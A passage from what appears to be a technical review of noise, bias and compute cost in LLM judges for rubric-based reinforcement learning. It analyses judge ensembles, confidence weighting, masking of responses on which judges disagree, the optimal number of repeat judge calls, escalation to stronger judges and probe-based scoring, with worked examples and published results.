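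The critique results fit less well. In the medical runs with Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-OSS-20B, bare verdicts left all rewards tied in 39% of groups, against 6% with the standard format. Yet the policies scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests with bare verdicts, and 0.261 and 0.321 with the standard format. Losing more groups to ties had no visible effect on test scores, though the ties were counted only over the first 80 steps of one run.

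Putting the verdict before the critique helped only with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, where the average gain over the standard format was 1.8 points. With GPT-OSS-20B, the gain was almost zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes mistaken critiques and then follows them. That could explain why a verdict before the critique is better than one after it, but not why it is better than a verdict with no critique. Qwen2.5-3B can't base a verdict on text it hasn't written yet, so only the instructions could make the verdicts differ between these two formats. But in all eight comparisons with this judge, policies trained with a critique after the verdict did as well as or better than those trained with no critique, by 1.0 point on average. If that isn't chance, the wording of the instructions changed the judge's verdicts in a way that mattered more than their repeatability.

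The results were less clear with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons. Putting the verdict first also did better in three of four, by at most 0.9 points, but did worse in the fourth by 3.5 points.

### Combining two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps on medical questions with each of five judges, then tried combinations of two. Each judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating without a critique. The table gives scores on the English part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini graded the trained models' responses, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used in training, regraded some of them.

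| Training reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with mask | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | – |
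| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weights and mask | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The choice of judge changed the score by 4.3 points, about half the gain from training with the best judge. The study didn't measure how scores varied across repeat calls, so it doesn't show how much of this spread is noise and how much is bias, but several judges clearly favoured longer responses. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, responses averaged 1,610 characters from the untrained policy and 4,742 from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, a length penalty more than halved the length of the trained policy's responses without lowering their score.

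The plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.307, between the two judges' individual scores. Averaging two judges may not beat the better one even if all their errors are independent noise, because the mean's error variance, (σ₁² + σ₂²)/4, is smaller than the better judge's σ₁² only if σ₂² is less than three times σ₁². The mean also gives more influence to whichever judge spreads its ratings more widely within a group.

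#### Dropping responses on which the judges disagree

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, called RaRE, adds two steps to the mean. The first is a mask. For each response, the trainer divides the gap between the two ratings by the length of the scale:

d = |rating_1 − rating_2| / (L − 1)

L is the highest possible rating. If d is above a threshold, the trainer replaces the response's reward with the mean of the unmasked responses in its group. Its advantage is then zero. In this example, ratings run from 1 to 5 and the threshold is 0.30:

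| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Mean | d | Advantage without mask | Advantage with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | −0.82 | −1.23 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.75 | −0.82 | 0 |

Masking D also changes the other advantages, because it raises the group mean and lowers the standard deviation.

Judges can disagree for reasons other than noise. Liu and colleagues examined later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The mask removed 25% of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than the DeepSeek model had. A gap this consistent in direction is mostly a difference in severity. If the gap were the same size for every response, it would cancel in GRPO, and there would be no reason to mask any responses.

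The gap varied, however. One rubric required the response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the response argued for overriding it. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The mask prevents GPT-4o-mini's mistake from rewarding this response, but it also discards DeepSeek's correct low rating. With a plain mean, the response would have been rated about 3.5 and had a negative advantage in a group of good responses.

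#### Weighting judges by confidence

The second step uses the probabilities that each judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. From these, the trainer calculates the judge's expected rating E and the variance of its distribution, Var. It then combines the two judges:

c = 1 / (1 + Var)

reward = (c_1 E_1 + c_2 E_2) / (5 (c_1 + c_2))

Suppose the first judge assigns 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09 and its confidence c is 0.92. The second judge assigns 50% each to 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its confidence is 0.5. The confidence-weighted rating is 3.71, compared with 3.55 for the plain mean, and the reward is 0.74.

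The weights usually matter less than in this example. A judge that splits its probability between two neighbouring ratings has a variance of at most 0.25, so its confidence is at least 0.8. If neither judge spreads its probability more widely than this, each gets at least 44% of the weight. Most of the change from a plain mean of sampled ratings then comes from using expected ratings, which removes sampling noise and breaks ties.

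Changing weights can also make the reward depend on judge severity again. Suppose the first judge rates every response one point higher than the second judge does. With fixed weights, this difference cancels within the group. But if the first judge's weight is 44% for one response and 56% for another, the response with the 56% weight gains 0.12 points unrelated to quality.

Without the mask, confidence weighting scored 0.330, slightly below either of its judges alone. With the mask it scored 0.364, and GLM-5.3-Flash also ranked that policy first. The masked Gemini–DeepSeek mean had a less consistent lead, beating DeepSeek alone by 0.9 points when GPT-4o-mini graded the responses but losing to it by 1.0 point when GLM-5.3-Flash did.

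The size of the mask's benefit is also uncertain. The mask added 4.0 points to the mean of Gemini and DeepSeek and 3.4 to the confidence-weighted pair. But when GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which responses to mask, it added 0.3 points.

#### How far one run can differ from another

Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds for the mean of Gemini and DeepSeek, testing on the 1,000-prompt subset. These two judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so the formula for d shows which gaps each threshold masks:

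| Threshold | Gap between ratings that triggers the mask | Responses masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.15 | 2 or more | 14% | 0.251 |
| 0.25 | 3 or more | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.30 | 3 or more | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.35 | 4 or more | 2% | 0.273 |

They conclude that 0.30 is the best threshold, with too much masking below it and too little above it. But a gap of three points gives a d of 0.33 and a gap of two gives 0.22, so thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 apply the same rule. The 2.9-point difference between those two runs must come from something else, most likely chance. It is also unclear why masking 2% of responses would lower the result by four points compared with masking none.

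If runs can differ by three or four points by chance, most of the differences between judges and methods on HealthBench are within that range. The study's confidence intervals, about one point either way on the full test, don't include variation between runs because they come from resampling the test prompts.

On GPQA Diamond, Liu and colleagues trained five policies per method with different random seeds. RaRE averaged 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. The difference isn't significant, and it amounts to less than one question on the 99-question test. They chose the threshold of 0.40 on the other half of the benchmark, where scores rose and fell as the threshold increased: 0.362 at 0.30, 0.380 at 0.40, 0.356 at 0.45 and 0.374 at 0.50.

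### Fixing the weights inside a judge's score

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* tries to remove one source of variation, the changing weights that a judge gives to different travellers' wishes. The paper's method, DecompR, sets the weights before anyone writes a plan, with larger weights for travellers whose needs are harder to meet. The judge then scores the plan for each traveller separately, and a formula combines the scores.

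In the paper's example, three travellers have weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and their satisfaction scores for a plan are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights would give the plan an overall score of 0.72, but the fixed weights give it 0.55 because the plan neglects the traveller who is hardest to please.

The researchers trained a 30B Qwen policy with this reward and with three others: one overall score (direct), five quality dimensions with fixed weights (rubric), and a list of yes-or-no checks (checklist). They tested the policies on 650 new tasks, three times each:

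| Training reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| Direct | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| (Before training) | 6.17 | 48.11 |

DecompR clearly performs best, but steadier weights are unlikely to be the main reason. In the paper's test with Gemini 3 Flash, changes in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores across rewritten versions of the same plan. In the earlier example of a group of eight, removing 7% of the noise variance would raise the chance that the response one point above the mean gets the right sign only from about 86% to 87%.

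DecompR also differs from the other rewards in ways that affect bias. It checks facts with tools and constraints with programs, and gives a subjective checklist at most 20% of the weight. Its weights are designed to favour travellers whom other rewards neglect, so the gain in fairness may simply reflect a different goal.

Results from the other three rewards give little support to the idea that a steadier score trains a better policy. Rewriting plans for five or eight travellers caused about twice as much variance in the direct score as in the rubric score, but training on the direct score produced the policy with the higher utility.

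The paper's claim that DecompR's advantage grows with task difficulty holds only for fairness. Compared with the direct reward, DecompR raised fairness by 3% on easy tasks and 11% on hard ones, but its gain in utility shrank from 11% to 6%. The theory predicts the largest benefit where travellers' satisfaction differs most, and the researchers expect it to differ most on hard tasks, so the utility results are evidence against the theory.

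### The experiment that would isolate noise

A literature search found no training run that changed only the number of calls to one judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close. It keeps the policy, data and training settings fixed and compares yes-or-no verdicts from an 8B judge with probabilities from a classifier that reads a frozen judge's internal state. But the classifier has its own bias, and its probabilities also break ties.

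The confidence-weighted runs in *Judging the Judges* used expected ratings, which removed nearly all the sampling noise because the judges returned only a rating. Without the mask, the resulting policy still did no better than one trained with either judge alone. With the mask, switching from whole-number ratings to weighted expected ratings raised the score from 0.295 to 0.364. That switch also changed the rating scale, the number of ties, the weights and the choice of masked responses, so neither result isolates the effect of noise.

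One reason for the gap is the compute required. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) says that the strongest test would be to train a separate policy with each judge, but that this would take several full runs. The researchers instead had each judge pick the best of eight responses in a knockout tournament. Their best judge's picks won 7.6 percentage points more creative-writing comparisons than those of a judge trained with Dr. GRPO. However, the policy isn't updated during a tournament, so it can't learn the judge's weaknesses.

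A direct experiment would use one judge with one prompt and sample it at a temperature above 0. Three versions of the reward would separate noise from ties:

| Reward | Judge noise | Ties | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Full | Many | Same |
| Mean of 16 calls | One sixteenth of the variance | Few | Same |
| Mean of 16 calls plus a random error the size of one call's noise | Full | Few | Same |

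Comparing the second and third versions would show the effect of noise, and comparing the first and third would mostly show the effect of ties. The size of the added error should match how much each response's scores vary across the 16 calls, because judges are less consistent on borderline responses. Running all three versions with and without division by the group's standard deviation would show how much of the harm comes from that step.

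The experiment would need many runs. If scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point difference with 80% power takes about 16 runs per version, and detecting a two-point difference takes four. Most comparisons with real judges have used far fewer runs.

The researchers should also record a reference score throughout training, either from a model in a different family or from people. If noise only slows learning, the noisy policies should start behind and then catch up. If the judge has an exploitable bias, averaging could make the policy worse. The training reward would rise faster, but the reference score would start to fall sooner.

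## What variance reduction costs, and what published training recipes do

If the judge checks each rubric criterion in a separate call, the number of judge calls in one training step is

prompts × responses per prompt × criteria × repeats

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about scientific documents. Each training step used 64 prompts with 32 responses each. The judge scored each response on all 5 to 10 rubric criteria in one call, so a step took 2,048 calls.

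Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, and every call has 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. Lail and Markham list GPT-5.4's prices as $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which makes 0.55 cents per call:

| How the judge scores a response | Calls per step | Cost per step | Cost of 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 2,048 | $11 | $3,400 |
| One call per criterion | 16,384 | $90 | $27,000 |
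| One call per criterion, four repeats | 65,536 | $360 | $108,000 |

The cost in the first row is somewhat low because a call that covers eight criteria has a longer prompt and a longer reply. The cost in the last row can be too high because some providers return several replies to one request and charge for the prompt only once. Four repeats would then cost about $238 per step. When Lail and Markham used this option, eight GPT-5.4 ratings cost five times as much as one.

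A pairwise judge that compares every pair in a group of G responses needs G(G − 1)/2 calls, which is 6 for a group of 4 and 120 for a group of 16.

### Another call or another response

Money spent on repeat calls could instead pay for more responses, which also make the gradient less noisy. Suppose a trainer has a fixed budget B per step and scores each of n responses k times. Let c_j be the price of a judge call and c_r the price of everything else a response requires, mainly generating it and updating the policy on it. The budget then pays for

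n = B / (c_r + k·c_j)

responses. Let S be the standard deviation that comes from sampling responses and N the standard deviation of the judge noise in one call. The variance of the gradient is proportional to (S² + N²/k)/n, and substituting for n gives

(S² + N²/k)(c_r + k·c_j) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

S²·c_r + N²·c_j + k·S²·c_j + N²·c_r/k

Only the last two depend on k. One grows with k and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

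k = (N/S) × √(c_r/c_j)

Since k must be a whole number, it is easier to ask whether one more call is worth its price. Going from k calls to k + 1 pays if c_j/c_r is less than (N/S)²/(k(k + 1)). When noise and sampling variation are equal, a second call pays if it costs less than half as much as a response, a third if it costs less than a sixth, and a fourth if it costs less than a twelfth. The best number of calls is then:

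| Price of a call relative to a response | N is half of S | N equals S | N is twice S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One tenth | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| One hundredth | 5 | 10 | 20 |

If N equals S and a judge call costs a tenth as much as generating a response, three calls per response give 21% lower variance than one call for the same total budget. Two or four calls do almost as well. Sixteen calls give 26% higher variance than one, because the budget covers far fewer responses.

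The spread of true quality within a group roughly approximates S. In the earlier calculation from Sunkavalli's essay scores, the noise was slightly larger than that spread. For such a group, three and four judge calls per response work about equally well if each call takes a tenth as much compute as generating a response.

Extra calls cost less when repeats share the prompt, so more of them are worthwhile. Lail and Markham put the cost of eight ratings at five times that of one, which implies that the prompt accounts for about 43% of the cost of a single rating and the reply for 57%. The trainer pays for the prompt once per response, so its cost belongs in c_r. When N equals S, the best number of calls rises from three to four if the first call costs a tenth as much as a response, and from one to two if it costs as much as a response.

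#### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that errors on separate calls are independent, that S and N are the same for every response, and that the trainer doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. It also covers only the precision of the gradient. Sampling another response to a hard prompt might produce the first correct one, which extra calls on the existing responses can't do. But extra calls break ties between whole-number scores, which can give the policy something to learn from.

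Judge bias doesn't appear in the formula because making more calls or sampling more responses doesn't reduce it. The expected squared error of the gradient is the squared bias plus the variance, and only the variance depends on k. Bias does affect how large a total budget is worthwhile. If the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1, doubling the budget lowers the error only from 5 to 4.5, while halving the judge's bias at the original budget would lower it to 2.

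#### Prices in real training runs

The ratio of c_j to c_r varies a lot between training setups. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that a run took 11 hours and 12 minutes with an 8B judge that wrote a verdict for each criterion, and 8 hours and 52 minutes with a much faster judge. Scoring every response once with the slower judge added about a quarter to the training time. If noise equalled sampling variation, a second round of verdicts would be worth the time, but a third would not.

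In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an 8B judge on one machine and trained the policy on seven others. If all eight were equally busy, judging a response took a seventh as much compute as producing it and training on it. Three rounds of scoring would then be best when N equals S.

For Bhattarai and colleagues, judge calls took up most of the elapsed time, even with 32 workers sending requests in parallel. A call took more time than generating a response, so a second call per response would be worth the time only if the judge's noise were more than 1.4 times the sampling variation. Their choice of 32 responses per prompt with one call each may well have been a good use of the time.

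### Sending only some cases to a stronger judge

Another way to save money is to use a cheap scorer for most responses and an expensive judge for the rest. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B that compares two responses and predicts the difference in their rewards. The model also measures its uncertainty by estimating how much the pair differs from its training data. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which picks a winner or declares a tie.

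They compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two benchmarks of response pairs:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | – | 68.0 | – |
| About 10% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| About 25% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
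| About 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | – | 88.1 | – |

On RewardBench, sending 43% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 cut the time from 1,113 to 609 seconds and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. On RM-Bench, whose comparisons are harder, the same policy lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Counting calls slightly overstates the advantage of uncertainty-based selection over random selection, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs. But uncertainty-based selection is still more accurate when both methods get the same time. With 540 seconds on RewardBench, it reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for random selection.

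The evidence from training is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with four responses per prompt and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. The policy won 24.5% of comparisons before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Sending 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8% for uncertain pairs and 28.5% for random ones, but sending a random 6% lowered it to 26.5%. Better verdicts on a few pairs shouldn't make a policy worse, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. Combining the two kinds of score may also hurt training, since the method treats each of DeepSeek-R1's decisions as almost certain, which gives those pairs a large weight in the advantages. DeepSeek-R1 didn't judge every pair in any run, so the results don't show how much of its benefit remains when it judges only some of them.

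This method mainly corrects bias in the reward model. Xu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about unfamiliar pairs, which a better judge can resolve, from uncertainty about close pairs, on which people disagree. They route pairs using only the first kind of uncertainty, but judge noise is likely to be greatest on close pairs.

#### Escalating when scores vary

Lail and Markham did use judge noise to decide where to spend money. GPT-5.4 mini rated each RewardBench 2 response eight times. In one method, the standard deviation of those ratings determined how many times GPT-5.4 would rate the same response. In another, it determined how much weight GPT-5.4's mean rating received in a blend of the two judges. Costs in the table are relative to one GPT-5.4 call per response:

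| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.4 call | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| More GPT-5.4 calls where ratings vary (at most two on average) | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| Eight GPT-5.4 mini calls | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Blend of both judges | 80.2% | 6.1 |
| Eight GPT-5.4 calls | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight Claude Haiku 4.5 calls | 84.8% | 1.3 |

Neither form of escalation justified its cost. Giving extra GPT-5.4 calls to responses with variable ratings was less accurate than using GPT-5.4 mini's eight ratings directly. The reported cost of 1.6 seems to leave out the GPT-5.4 mini calls used to measure the variation, because two GPT-5.4 replies with a shared prompt cost about 1.6 on their own. Including the GPT-5.4 mini calls would bring the total to about 2.8. Making two GPT-5.4 calls for every response gave an accuracy of 77.3%, so targeting the calls showed no benefit over spreading them evenly. However, the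 targeted result comes from only about 340 test examples and has a margin of error of 4.7 points.

The standard deviation of the ratings predicted errors poorly. A wrong judgment had more variable ratings than a right one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Escalating cases by variance misses those where the judge is consistently wrong. Lail and Markham also found that replacing the scores of some responses rarely changed which of the four ranked first.

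Targeting could still help a trainer whose only aim is to reduce noise. If errors are independent, the best plan is to give each response a number of calls proportional to the standard deviation of its noise. The earlier judge is 98% consistent on clear responses but decides at random on the borderline quarter. For an average of four calls, the best split is about 2.4 calls for each clear response and 8.7 for each borderline one, which makes the average noise variance 31% lower than four calls for every response. But this assumes that the trainer knows which responses are borderline. A quick check for disagreement between two calls would miss about half of them, because two random verdicts agree half the time.

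The results favour the simpler approach of calling a cheap judge several times. Eight calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 were more accurate than eight calls to the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 82.7% at about four times the cost. These accuracies overstate how much repeated calls would help training, because much of the gain on this benchmark came from breaking ties. Showing the judge one scored example raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by up to 2.1 points with a single call, but it added almost nothing with eight calls.

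### Reading verdicts from a judge's activations

A judge can score a response without generating text. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Qwen3-1.7B processes the question, the response and one criterion, and the probe converts the activations at the last token into a probability that the response meets the criterion. The reward has no sampling noise because nothing is sampled.

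The researchers trained the probe on 3,766 verdicts that GPT-4o had given on 500 responses, at a cost of about $2.43. They then used it to train a 4B Qwen policy on science questions, and compared the result with a policy trained on written verdicts from Qwen3-8B:

| Judge | Total judge time | Elapsed training time | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with probe | 2.3 hours | 8 h 52 min | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
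| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 25.0 hours | 11 h 12 min | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |
| (Before training) | – | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |

The probe cut judge time by 91% but elapsed time by only 21%, because the judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of training took just as long as before. Part of the reduction in judge time came from using a smaller model. If judge time were proportional to model size, the size difference would account for a factor of 4.7, and skipping the written verdict would account for the remaining factor of about 2.3.

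The higher policy score is less convincing because the intervals overlap and each policy comes from one training run. GPT-4o also graded the final policies, which favors a probe trained to imitate GPT-4o. In a blind check, people preferred the probe-trained policy in 72 of 100 cases and the untrained one in 6, so training clearly helped, but the check didn't compare the two trained policies.

Larger probes agreed better with GPT-4o on fixed responses but trained worse policies, which scored 0.588 with a 4B model and 0.506 with an 8B one. In a sample of eight groups from late in training, the 8B probe scored nearly every response close to the maximum, which left the policy little to learn from. Removing the noise of written verdicts therefore doesn't guarantee a useful spread of scores.

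### Published judge settings

The published rubric recipes differ mainly in how many criteria they put in one call:

| Recipe | Responses per step | Criteria per call | Judge calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and colleagues | 2,048 | All 5 to 10 | 2,048 |
| Lv, Chen and colleagues | 896 | Up to 4 | About 2,700 |
| *Small Language Models as Judges* (written verdicts) | 32 | 1 | About 240 |

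The figure for Lv, Chen and colleagues is for HealthBench, where rubrics average 11.5 criteria, so most responses need about three calls. Over their 350 training steps, that is more than 900,000 calls.

Bhattarai and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0.1, and Lv, Chen and colleagues set it to 0. Neither group calls the same judge repeatedly on the same criteria. At such low temperatures, repeated calls would mostly return the same scores, so to benefit from averaging, a trainer would also have to raise the temperature.

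#### Averaging over criteria

Bhattarai and colleagues argue that a rubric itself reduces noise. If errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the noise variance of the total score is

τ² / M_eff, where M_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

and w stands for the criterion weights. Eight equally weighted criteria cut the variance to an eighth. With weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, M_eff is only 2.8, because one criterion contributes half of the total.

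The assumption of independence is doubtful in their setup, because the judge scores all the criteria in one call. With eight criteria, separate calls would make the errors more independent but take eight times as many calls. A trainer could instead use those eight calls to get eight overall scores and average them. If an overall score is as noisy as a score on one criterion, this reduces the noise just as much. A rubric may still be better because it tells the judge what to look for, but that reduces bias rather than noise.

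Their recipe also adds noise by giving a response zero reward when the judge's reply doesn't fit the required format. Suppose a group of 32 responses has an average reward of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If one of them gets a zero this way, its advantage falls to about −4.5, and the standard deviation rises enough to shrink the other advantages by about a third. If 1% of replies fail, 28% of groups contain at least one failure, but retrying the failed requests would remove this noise with only about 1% more calls. Lail and Markham retried failed requests up to three times.

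#### Criteria that depend on each other

Lv, Chen and colleagues improved the reward without any extra judge calls during training. Most rubric rewards add up the criteria as if they were independent, so a response can earn credit for using evidence well even if the evidence is false. Before training, a language model marks which criteria depend on others. The trainer then reduces a criterion's score when the criterion it depends on probably isn't met:

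adjusted score = score × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here q is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on, and λ is the share of credit that remains if that criterion fails. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for weak dependence, 0.2 for strong dependence and 0 for criteria that apply only under a certain condition. If a response scores 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.3 for factual accuracy, and the evidence criterion depends strongly on accuracy, its adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40.

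The calculation takes 4 milliseconds per response. With the same judge and the same number of calls, it raised a Qwen policy's HealthBench score from 56.7 to 62.9, averaged over three training runs. A version with randomly rearranged dependencies scored 55.8, so the gain depends on using the correct dependencies. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 graded the policies with HealthBench's official procedure.

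This corrects bias but could increase noise, because an error on one criterion now affects those that depend on it. A stricter version, which removed all credit whenever a required criterion failed, scored 54.6, worse than simple addition. Lv, Chen and colleagues suggest that all-or-nothing rules discard deserved partial credit when the judge's scores are noisy, but they didn't vary the noise to test this.

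#### Comparing every pair

NVIDIA's recipes use a much larger judge. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about two responses, score each and then rank them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge and compares all pairs of responses to a prompt, with the stated aim of getting high-quality training signals.

Comparing all pairs is a form of repeated scoring. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports a group size of 16 for its GRPO training. In a group of that size, each response receives 15 scores, and since every judge call scores two responses, this takes 7.5 calls per response. Averaging the 15 scores would reduce judge noise and the effect of particular opponents, but it would not remove a preference that the judge shows in every comparison. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also adjusts rewards for length to encourage shorter responses.

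Comparing each response with only four others would cut the calls for a group of 16 from 120 to 32. Under the allocation formula, the full set of comparisons makes sense only if the judge is very noisy or a call takes very little compute compared with generating a response. A 235B judge that reasons before it scores is unlikely to use that little.

A recipe can also waste output tokens. The judge prompt in *RLAR* (2026), a system that chooses between different reward tools, asks for a score from 0 to 10 followed by an explanation, which comes too late to affect the score. A trainer could stop the reply after the number and use the saved tokens for more calls. *RLAR* used eight A100 processors for reward models and eight newer H100s for training, so scoring took up a substantial share of the hardware.

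#### The missing measurement

Choosing the number of judge calls per response requires knowing the relative time or money each call takes, how noisy the judge is, and how much quality varies within a group of responses. Bhattarai and colleagues report that judge calls took up most of the elapsed time, but they don't report how much scores vary between calls. They also acknowledge that they haven't measured the judge's reliability against people or other judges. Readers therefore can't tell whether one call per response was enough.

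A trainer could measure N and S by taking 50 groups from a training run, picking eight responses from each and scoring every response four times. This takes 1,600 judge calls, fewer than Bhattarai and colleagues used in a single training step. The variation between repeat scores gives N. The variation between responses in the same group, minus the part due to noise, gives an estimate of S, although this estimate also includes any bias that differs between responses.
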